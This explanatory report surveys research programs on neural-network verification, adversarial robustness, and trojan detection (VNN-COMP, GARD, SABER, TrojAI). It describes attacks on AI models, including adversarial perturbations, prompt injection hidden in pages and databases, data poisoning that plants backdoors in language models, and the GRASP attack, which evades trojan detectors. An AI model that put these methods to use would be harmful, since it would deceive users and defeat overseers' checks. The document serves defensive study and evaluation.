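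Even a complete proof about a neural network doesn't establish that the vehicle it controls is safe, because the network's output moves the vehicle, which changes the next input, and small uncertainties can grow with each step. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual test of tools for analyzing such loops. One of its 12 problems is a cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tools have to determine whether the following car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The proof would cover only initial speeds within a band of 0.2 meters per second. Such a narrow proof can still be useful. The National Science Foundation (NSF) lists a paper that guarantees an aircraft's safety in ten encounters with another aircraft at the same altitude, despite uncertainty about their initial positions.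 Proving safety over a long journey through unpredictable traffic is much harder.

### Aircraft, ground vehicles and an underwater vehicle

DARPA tested the tools on real machines after the first 18 months. Its *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes three demonstrations, and the proofs have a different role in each.

Boeing worked on taxiing with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. Berkeley's toolkit, VerifAI, used formal models to search for failures at the design stage. The team also built an "eyes-closed" safety system, which detects abnormal inputs and chooses a safe response. In tests with a small aircraft, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When something obscured the camera, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA credits the formal models with providing assurance but doesn't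 name any proven property of the vision network. The protection depended on the system detecting the problem and on the aircraft having somewhere safe to stop, which is reasonable to assume on a taxiway but not in the air.

Proof was more central to the work on a ground vehicle, the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle that HRL Laboratories worked on with an Army research center. HRL's tools calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use, and simulations confirmed that those circumstances led to unsafe behavior. On the vehicle itself, a learned component sorted laser measurements into ground and not-ground so that the vehicle could avoid obstacles. HRL's computer-checked proofs of safety were about mathematical models of the learned components. The proofs apply to the vehicle only if it behaves like the models, so HRL added a monitor that measured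 how far the two diverged. This was probably the best example of Neema's idea, though DARPA doesn't specify which properties HRL proved.

The underwater vehicle mostly showed that learning was useful. Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on a vehicle that had to inspect seafloor equipment without a map of the area. It needed only basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, completed in one mission what would normally take several, and used much less time and energy. Vanderbilt supplied software for designing, training, verifying and monitoring the learned components. DARPA reports that the vehicle navigated safely on a test mission, but its account doesn't mention a proof of safety.

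DARPA published no accident rates or numbers of trials for any of the three, and didn't compare them with the targets for scale and monitoring. Neema said at the time that the technology still needed important work before real-world use, including better coverage of hazards and of changes in the environment.

### How large a network can be

The annual VNN-COMP contest gives a better idea of what verifiers can handle. Organizers run every tool on comparable hardware, award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN with branch and bound, won every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. It won again in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. By the following year there were 13, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues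 (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report, and α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Some of its results were:

| Network | Parameters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
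| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Verification tools have made real progress. When researchers first studied the collision-avoidance networks, some questions took days to answer, and the computations for others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all of them with a limit of about two minutes per question. Vanderbilt's Assured Autonomy team had used VGG-16 as its example of the scale it wanted to reach, and the best tool now handles the contest's questions about that network. Further progress may also take less work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers.

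The number of parameters turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which should leave most of the network's units in a known state. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use more complicated operations than ReLU, and straight lines fit those less well. (A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but I would not rely on that.)

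The people who proposed the transformer questions had removed most of the images with a known counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored 100%. ACT produced far fewer proofs than α,β-CROWN on ordinary image classifiers, and it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest. Verifiers, like other software, have bugs. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that separate software can check.

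Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. For one set of questions, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used image classifiers trained to make proofs possible. On a standard set of small photos, the best one classified about 85% correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that tiny changes to the pixels would not change its answer.

Proving that large language models are safe is still far out of reach. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solvers and bounding methods so far apply only to small networks, though it predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes a different approach, matching types of transformer with simpler abstract machines whose abilities and limits mathematicians already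 understand.

A proof in the contest's language task covers only part of the system and only some of its possible inputs. The task is meant to help chatbots recognize when a user asks whether they are human, and to screen medical questions. An existing language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists. The tools verify only the classifier. For each sentence, they check a box of numbers that contains a collection of rewordings. Another rewording could fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence.

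### What a proof leaves out

Critics of formal verification object that a proof covers only what someone thought to specify. For example, one set of 100 questions in the contest is about whether an indoor robot will still recognize an object after its camera moves slightly, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimeter. α,β-CROWN answered 99 of them, but a robot that bumps into a table will move its camera much further. The proofs about the taxiing network have a subtler gap, because they use runway images generated by a second neural network and so don't cover real runways that look different.

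Defenders reply that every method of assurance rests on assumptions, and that a proof at least makes them explicit. A test drive, for example, relies on the unstated assumption that next year's roads will resemble this year's. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guarantee as always relative to a safety specification and a model of the world. Once engineers have written an assumption down, they can challenge it, test it or, as HRL did, use a monitor to check it.

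The reply is convincing for a requirement such as a steering limit, which engineers can write as an inequality and monitor directly. It is weaker for vision, since nobody can write a formula that covers every image containing a pedestrian, and weaker still for a language model meant to give honest advice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. Those techniques include proofs that the code a model writes, or the software that contains the model, meets a precise specification. The paper adds that further work may help make such assurances sound and practical.

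### Two successors: ANSR and AIQ

DARPA's next program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), tried to make the systems themselves easier to verify. In its June 2022 call for proposals, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning is opaque and fragile, while systems built on explicit rules and logic can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR would combine the two. For instance, a neural network might identify the vehicles at a junction while explicit rules determine which may go first, and engineers could then verify the rules separately.

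The program entered DARPA's budget in fiscal year 2023, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025). DARPA announced in September 2023 that it had selected the research teams (*ANSRs to Hard AI Questions*, 2023). SRI puts its share at $5.4 million (*Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*).

There is little evidence that the combination works at scale. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, which describes one of the funded projects, acknowledges that no convincing, large examples have yet confirmed the claimed benefits. The same contract supported the 2026 verification contest, so ANSR money has also helped to measure progress on ordinary neural networks. Splitting a system into a neural network and a set of rules doesn't remove the hardest part of the problem, because if the network fails to detect a truck,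 even perfectly verified rules can still send the vehicle into its path.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) program addresses generative models that Assured Autonomy's methods cannot handle. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, DARPA criticizes evaluators for giving AI systems quizzes designed for people, since a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. AIQ will test whether mathematics, together with better measurement, can guarantee what a model can do, and when and why it will fail.

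Proposals for AIQ were due in August 2024. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy* describes two 18-month phases, the first on specific problems and the second on combinations of problem classes and model architectures. One group of teams develops the theory. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* notes that DARPA wanted these teams to be led by people with deep expertise in fields such as mathematics and statistics. A second group checks the theories against real models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the software company's $3.7 million contract to do this with a toolkit called MAGNET, which will generate difficult and unfamiliar test questions.

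Suppose a theory predicts that a model will solve at least 90% of a certain type of arithmetic problem, however the user words it. MAGNET could produce thousands of rewordings and count the correct answers. A score of 80% would be strong evidence against the theory, while 95% would support it without proving it. The guarantee would therefore still depend on the mathematics and its assumptions.

It is too early to judge AIQ. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a contract award to SRI on May 15, 2025, and by that December Kitware had a workshop paper on "evaluation cards," which state in advance what a test is meant to show. If the first phase began with the SRI contract, it ended around November 2026, and the second will run until about May 2028.

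## Did work on adversarial attacks make AI models more robust?

Research on adversarial attacks has made models more robust to the kinds of attack they were trained to resist, but nobody has found a general defense. DARPA's main effort was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which opened in 2019 and was due to end in 2024. Its best-documented products are tools for testing defenses, which the field needed because poor tests had made many weak defenses look strong.

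### How small changes fool a model

When it launched GARD, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign. A person would still recognize the sign, but a self-driving car's model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

Other alterations are too faint for a person to notice. For example, a simple model might multiply each of a photo's 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. It labels the photo "truck" if the total is above zero and "bus" if it is below. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the total for one photo of a truck is 2. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and brightens all the others by 0.03. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3, to −1, so the model labels the photo "bus."

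Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.03, a hundredth as much. A model can therefore handle grainy photos well and still be easy to attack. Neural networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but they often behave much like them when the changes are this small.

### Training a model on attacks

The standard defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while training it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the goal is:

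min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, θ is the model's weights, and E is the average over images. The inner part (max) finds the change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer part (min) chooses the weights that make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

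The worst change is easy to calculate for the truck model, but developers have to search for it with a neural network. They move every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, undo any change beyond the limit, and repeat. *ARMOR++* (2026) used this method to train a deepfake detector (a model that recognizes AI-generated images), altering half of the training images with ten steps each and a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. Each step takes about as much computation as ordinary training on one image, so this training takes roughly six times as much computation as usual.

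DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the program's call for proposals, described adversarial training as promising but slow. More seriously, adversarial training protects only against the type of change that developers chose in advance. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so it may still fool a model trained to resist faint changes to every pixel.

Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose faint textures distinguish trucks from buses 99% of the time, while overall shape does so 90% of the time. An attacker can reverse the textures without anyone noticing, so adversarial training pushes the model to rely on shape, and it then makes more mistakes on images that nobody has altered.

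### Why so many defenses failed

Some defenses stop a particular attack without fixing the model. For example, a defense might resize every photo by a random amount before the model classifies it. An attack calculated for one size often fails at another, so the defense does well in a simple test. But an attacker who knows about the resizing can search for a change to the photo that works at many sizes. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, because the attacker designs it for that defense.

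In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), researchers looked for weak points in the papers and source code of 13 published defenses, then designed attacks tailored to each. They got past all 13. These were all the defenses they had initially selected, so none that held were left out. They concluded that a convincing claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, not that the ideas behind the defenses were worthless.

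Weak defenses continued to pass peer review. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports hundreds of new defenses a year and describes an attack on one accepted at a top security venue. The attack reduced the accuracy of the defense's official models to 0%. It could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its full range, which a person might well notice. But tests from a standard checklist for evaluating defenses had already shown signs that something was wrong.

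If an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak, and a test score alone can't show which. Formal verification can settle the question for some networks, but usually only for very small changes to the input. In other cases, confidence in a defense depends on how hard skilled people have tried to break it, which made evaluation GARD's central problem.

### How GARD measured success

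DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program in which one group of researchers would develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, another would build defenses, and a third would build a testbed. To keep the tests objective, organizations working on the testbed could not also work on theory or defenses. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios, including at least one per phase that would take place in the physical world. Every team building defenses had to protect models that analyze still images, plus sound, video or both. The program also covered poisoned training data, which can plant a trojan in a model.

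Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher, became GARD's program manager shortly before the work began, because the manager who had designed the program left unexpectedly. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, a podcast interview, he counted about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while companies did most of the work on testing. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology. I-Connect007's *Intel Joins GA Tech in Darpa Program to Mitigate Machine Learning Attacks* describes their use of "coherence" to improve object detection. Coherence roughly means that what a model detects should make sense in context, so a truck shouldn't turn into a bus between two frames of a video.

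DARPA's call defined two main scores. The first is the share of lost accuracy that a defense recovers, and the second compares its improvement with that of an existing defense, such as adversarial training:

recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement ratio = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack with no defense. B and M are its accuracy under attack with the existing defense and with the new one. Suppose these are 90%, 10%, 40% and 60%. The new defense recovers 50 of the 80 lost percentage points, a score of about 0.63, and its improvement ratio is 50/30, or about 1.7. That would meet DARPA's targets for the first phase but not the second:

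| Input | Phase 1: recovery / ratio | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

The final targets were strange because a new defense could meet them only if existing defenses worked poorly. In this example, even a perfect defense, restoring accuracy to 90%, would have a ratio of only 80/30, or about 2.7. A defense can reach a ratio of 3 only if the existing one recovers no more than a third of the lost accuracy. A ratio of 100 requires an existing defense that recovers no more than 1%, so the targets for sound and video made sense only if current defenses were almost useless.

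If the evaluators' attack is poorly suited to a new defense, M will be too high, and so will both scores. This made it awkward that DARPA limited GARD to published attacks and did not allow its research teams to invent new ones. The testbed team could adapt published attacks to new scenarios, but a good adaptive attack on a new defense may need an idea that nobody has published.

IARPA's SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) program addressed attacks that extract private data, which GARD did not cover. In January 2019, Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* noted that IARPA was looking for ways to protect information about people in a training dataset. A model is often more confident about examples it was trained on, so an attacker who can query a medical model may be able to work out whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. Defenses against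 altered inputs don't solve this problem, because a model can reveal private data even when all its answers are correct.

### What GARD produced

GARD's testbed, Armory, lets evaluators run the same attacks against many defenses and reproduce the results. Its developers gave attacks and defenses standard formats so users can swap different ones in and out. They built Armory on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM developed before GARD and the program later expanded. Draper said ART is mainly for people who build AI systems and Armory for people who test them, including people testing systems bought from someone else.

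Two other products address common weaknesses in testing. DARPA (2021) describes APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches in the physical world. Physical tests matter because some defenses protect only images already inside a computer. Google Research contributed a set of "test dummies," defenses with known flaws, so that researchers can practice trying to work out why each one fails. Draper compared this openness to that of cryptography, where methods improve because anyone can try to break them.

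It is much harder to tell how well GARD's own defenses worked. The program's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the tools but gives no recovery scores or improvement ratios. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. He gave no figures, and even a state-of-the-art defense can fail often.

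Draper was more cautious. He didn't expect any defense to last forever, but hoped developers who used ART could quickly install new ones as attackers found ways around the old ones. He also thought practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but nobody can yet do the same for the robustness of a neural network.

### Robustness in 2026

Adversarial training still helps protect image models, but not completely. *ARMOR++* reports that a deepfake detector retrained this way classified 94.6% of ordinary images correctly. The strongest conventional attack tested against it succeeded only 6% of the time, while the paper's own method, in which AI agents combine several kinds of attack, succeeded 20% of the time. When the defense was random resizing instead, the two attacks succeeded 9% and 28% of the time.

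These figures probably underestimate the danger, because the researchers did not redesign their attack for either defense. They acknowledged that any broader claim of robustness would need a fully adaptive test.

Language models are harder to protect in this way because ε has no obvious equivalent in text. An attacker can write anything, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A major concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or database that an AI agent will read while working for someone else.

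Developers can still use the basic idea of adversarial training. *WARD* (2026) trained a guard model to detect prompt injections aimed at agents that use the web. An attacking model wrote injections until it had ten that fooled the guard for each website or platform, and the guard then trained on them. This resembles the min-max objective, except that the attacking model searches through text with no fixed limit. It can easily miss the worst case, so a guard that stops everything the attacking model tries may still fail against a more inventive human attacker.

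Some guardrails do well in tests. *CausalArmor* (2026) includes an experiment in which the attacker could read an agent's conversation with its user and plant suitable instructions in a database. These were the results for an agent that used Google's Gemini 3 Pro:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Score on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 74% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 65% |
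| PiGuard, a classifier | 6% | 55% |
| CausalArmor | 4% | 71% |

PiGuard stopped most attacks but also interfered with legitimate work, while CausalArmor stopped slightly more with little disruption. The result is impressive, but it comes from CausalArmor's own developers. The attacker also adapted only to the conversation, and an attack designed to defeat the guardrail would be harder to withstand. Many defenses that failed in 2020 had looked good until someone designed attacks specifically for them.

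### SABER: attacking real machines

DARPA's later program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), pays people to attack AI systems rather than defend them. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to test ground vehicles and drones that the military could soon use. It focuses on models that detect or classify things, not on generative AI.

DARPA argued in its 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that laboratory studies may exaggerate the danger of adversarial attacks. Researchers usually control the model's input completely and can see its weights. On a battlefield, a printed patch has to work from different angles and distances, in glare and bad weather, and the attacker may know little about the model. SABER's red team therefore starts without passwords, model weights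 or backdoors. DARPA later told applicants that it would vary how much information the team gets, to find out how much difference access makes.

The red team can attack more than the model. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's program manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that an enemy could also interfere with sensors, communications or training data. For example, the team might break into a database and corrupt the images that developers will use to retrain a drone. The team may not hack a vehicle's steering directly, because it would learn nothing about the vehicle's AI that way.

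The first exercise is an attempt to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and the second is an attempt to make drones fail their missions. Each lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack as a share of its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and a, b and c reflect how much each factor matters. DARPA wants effectiveness to rise 40% above its starting level by the end of each exercise.

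The red team could reach that target without doing any more damage. Suppose each of the three factors has a weight of one third. If P is 0.9 and T and C are both 0.6, effectiveness is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Halving the time and cost raises it to 1/0.5, or 2, a 40% increase, although the vehicle still performs at 90% of its normal level. Cheap, fast attacks matter in war, but judging whether the vehicle is safe requires looking at P separately.

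SABER is also more secretive than GARD, which made its research public. DARPA expected some of SABER's work to be classified as secret, so the most useful results may never be published. BAE Systems, a defense company, won a $3.9 million contract on February 1, 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise will run until February 2027 and the drone exercise until November 2027. DARPA has not yet reported any results.

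## What did TrojAI show about finding hidden backdoors in AI models?

IARPA's TrojAI program showed that software can often find a trojan in a small AI model, especially if the inspector has similar models to compare it with. Detectors did much worse on large language models once the trojans became subtler, and nobody found a method that was certain to remove a trojan. Unlike GARD, which dealt mostly with attacks on models built in good faith, TrojAI studied models that the attacker had helped build. The program started work in 2020, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the results.

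### Why inspect finished models?

An attacker can plant a trojan by adding a few mislabeled examples to a model's training data. Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe stop signs that have yellow squares on them and are labeled "speed limit sign" in *Trojan Detection Evaluation*. A model trained on these examples still recognizes ordinary stop signs but misreads any that have a yellow square. The trigger can also be something that already exists in the world. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

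Attackers have many opportunities because few developers produce all of their own data and models. Some large image collections are spread across many websites, and an attacker who buys an expired web address can replace the images there. An attacker can also download a popular model, retrain it to contain a trojan, and upload it under a similar name. In some experiments, poisoning one in 20,000 training examples (0.005%) was enough.

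So far the danger is mostly potential. Reese and colleagues had seen no hidden triggers in real attacks, and when researchers ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack. (The detectors could have missed one, of course.)

TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models before anyone used them, rather than searching training data for poisoned examples, because an agency that buys a model often never sees the data. This makes trojans harder to find, since the inspector has neither an example of the trigger nor the data that might reveal who added what.

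### The test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with several research laboratories. Over the program, the evaluators released some models to teams and kept others for testing. About half of these 19,264 models contained trojans.

Each round usually had three sets of models. NIST published the first so that teams could develop their detectors, and withheld the other two. It scored detectors on the second set and used the third to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second. A team submitted its detector in a container, a file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a machine with no internet access and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which researchers outside the program could also enter. NIST withheld the two sets because IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically, and people with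 access to the models might have solved some cases by hand.

The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers that identified traffic signs, and the trigger was typically a colored shape on the sign. Later rounds covered models that analyze text, detect objects, recognize malware and play simple games, and the last rounds included language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The triggers also became more varied. Some worked only in one color or one part of the image, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. One made an object detector miss a particular zebra while it found all the others. In a driving simulation, a vehicle headed for an obstacle instead of its target if other objects moved alongside or behind it.

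NIST eventually settled on ROC-AUC as its main score. This is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned model a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.0. Suppose a detector scores three poisoned models 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It ranks eight of the nine possible poisoned-clean pairs correctly, missing only 0.4 against 0.6, so its ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

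ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks models, so this score doesn't mean the detector is right 89% of the time. An inspector still has to choose a cutoff. One who rejects every model that scores above 0.5 would miss one poisoned model and reject one clean one, making four correct decisions out of six.

### Looking for traces in the weights

The teams developed two main approaches. One is weight analysis, which searches for statistical traces of a trojan in a model's weights, usually without running the model. The inspector starts with a collection of similar models, some clean and some poisoned, and reduces each model's weights to summary numbers, such as the average and the largest weight in every layer. The inspector then trains a simple classifier to identify poisoned models from these numbers and applies it to the suspect model.

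A version from the University of California, San Diego needs only the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. Suppose a trojan makes a model label everything with a yellow square "speed limit." That class now has to accept a much wider range of inputs than the others, and as a result its row tends to accumulate large positive weights. If the rows of a five-class model add up to 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 4.8, a standard test for outliers divides the gap next to the extreme value by the whole range:

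Q = (4.8 − 2.2) / (4.8 − 1.9) ≈ 0.90

With five values, anything above about 0.71 counts as an outlier at the usual 95% level, so the inspector should be suspicious of the fifth class. The row sums are made up. The method is designed for trojans that affect every class, so one that affects only stop signs may produce a weaker signal.

Comparing individual weights is harder because two models can do the same thing with their neurons in different orders, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. One solution is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them. For small classifiers of handwritten digits, trained from scratch for an outside competition, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For one type of traffic-sign classifier in TrojAI, it lowered ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. Those models had probably started from the same pretrained network, so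 their neurons were already in matching positions and sorting removed useful information.

Weight analysis is usually fast. One team checked all the models in a malware round in about ten minutes. However, it requires suitable models for comparison, and it tends to work less well on larger models, where an attacker can spread the change over many weights and alter each only slightly. It also produces only a probability, with no trigger that the inspector could show to the model's supplier.

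### Working backward to the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger itself. The inspector picks a class, such as "speed limit," and searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model choose that class every time. In symbols, the search is for:

min_{m, p} E[ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), t) ] + λ|m|

Here x is a clean image, t is the class the inspector picked, and p is a pattern to paste onto the image. The mask m is 1 where the pattern covers the image and 0 elsewhere, and |m| is its size. The model's output is f, and the loss L is small when the model predicts t. E is the average over a set of clean images, and λ sets how strongly the search favors small patterns.

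The search starts with an arbitrary pattern and mask and adjusts them in small steps, much like the search for attacks in adversarial training, except that each step lowers the total. Software then repeats the search for every other class. Suppose the smallest patch that forces the model's choice covers 900 pixels for "yield," 850 for "stop," 1,000 for "no entry" and 40 for "speed limit." The speed limit patch is suspiciously small, so the inspector can test it by pasting it onto new images. If the model calls them all speed limit signs, that is direct evidence of a problem.

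This takes far more computation than weight analysis. If a trojan might affect only one class, the inspector has to consider every pair of classes, and a model with 100 classes has 9,900 of them. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University, concentrates on the searches making the most progress, such as those whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors were harder still, because one image can contain many objects. In one round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds, partly by dropping unpromising parts of the image early.

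Text needs a different kind of search from images, because a word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's color can. One Purdue method represents the unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every entry in the model's vocabulary, which has 30,522 entries for BERT, an early Google language model. The search adjusts the weights and gradually forces the mixture toward a single entry.

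For large language models, the Purdue team looked for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. Suppose a trojan makes a chatbot reply with a particular sentence of propaganda. Training on that sentence links its words so strongly that once the first word appears, the rest tend to follow even without the trigger. A tool called BAIT tries each entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word of a reply to ordinary prompts. If one entry keeps leading to the same unlikely sentence, BAIT flags the model. In its developers' tests, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the methods they adapted as baselines.

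Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and consistent, and it can fail against an attacker who prepares for it. Researchers in the program built an attack called GRASP, which changes how a poisoned model responds to inputs close to the trigger. Trigger inversion relies on those responses to search for the trigger. GRASP evaded inversion-based detectors without making the trojan less effective.

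### Results by type of model

These are the best ROC-AUC scores in Reese and colleagues' tables for each approach in selected rounds:

| Type of model | Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
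| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | Not reported | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion also scored between 0.92 and 0.95 in the 2021 rounds on text, which covered sentiment, names and question answering.

Results in the two rounds on object detectors depended heavily on how varied the tested models were. In August 2022, all the models came from one dataset and two designs, so a classifier could learn what a poisoned model of that kind looks like. The February 2023 round mixed datasets and designs. The best weight analysis fell to 0.75, and another version that had scored 0.96 in the earlier round dropped to 0.52, about the same as guessing. Trigger inversion still worked well because it tests each model's behavior directly.

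SRI, the research institute that achieved the perfect score credited to trigger inversion on game-playing agents, did not reconstruct triggers in that round. It measured how each part of an agent's surroundings influenced the agent's decisions. In a game where agents must avoid lava, a normal agent treats lava ahead as a reason to turn away, but a poisoned agent showed no such aversion, even with no trigger in sight. The same detector scored 0.98 on a new version of the game without adjustment, a rare case of successful transfer.

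High scores would also overstate a detector's practical usefulness, because about half of the test models contained trojans and very few real models probably do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a trojan. A detector that catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models would find nine trojans and raise 99 false alarms. It could help an agency decide which models to examine more closely, but the agency could hardly reject a supplier's model on that result alone.

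In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, two teams ranked all 12 test models perfectly, placing every poisoned model above every clean one. If six of the models had trojans, random guessing would do this only once in 924 attempts, so the result was unlikely to be luck. But these trojans were easy to find. The testers had trained each poisoned model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, and the models had memorized the phrases so well that they would complete them from the opening words. Given "mercury," one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer," the rest of its trigger.

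The testers then developed subtler trojans. The trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it changed the nature of the reply instead of producing set words. For example, a model would answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a made-up product related to it. It could generate advertisements that were not in its training data, so a tool like BAIT had no fixed sentence to find. Every detector scored below 0.6 on the 136 test models in the October 2024 round. By NIST's other main measure, the detectors' probabilities were also worse than answering "50%" every time.

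Trojans that work only some of the time can also be harder to detect. In a round on question answering, weakly planted trojans lowered ROC-AUC by a median of less than 0.05. In the April 2024 language-model round, ROC-AUC fell from 1.0 to near chance in the worst case. The size of that drop is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 models, but it shows that a perfect score on strong trojans does not always hold for weaker ones.

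The evaluators also tried interpretability tools, using sparse autoencoders to break down a model's internal activity and linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for a pattern in it. The results were mixed, and neither tool became a dependable detector.

### Overfitting and failed transfer

Detectors often did better on the published models than on the sealed ones, so they had partly memorized their training examples. Scores on the two sealed sets were similar in the image round that the evaluators checked most closely, which suggests that teams had not learned the answers by submitting repeatedly to the leaderboard.

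Specialization was a bigger problem. The evaluators tested detectors from each of three image rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for and poorly on the other two sets. Purdue's team did better over time, and some of its February 2021 detectors also worked well on models from the previous August. All of these models were image classifiers, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer.

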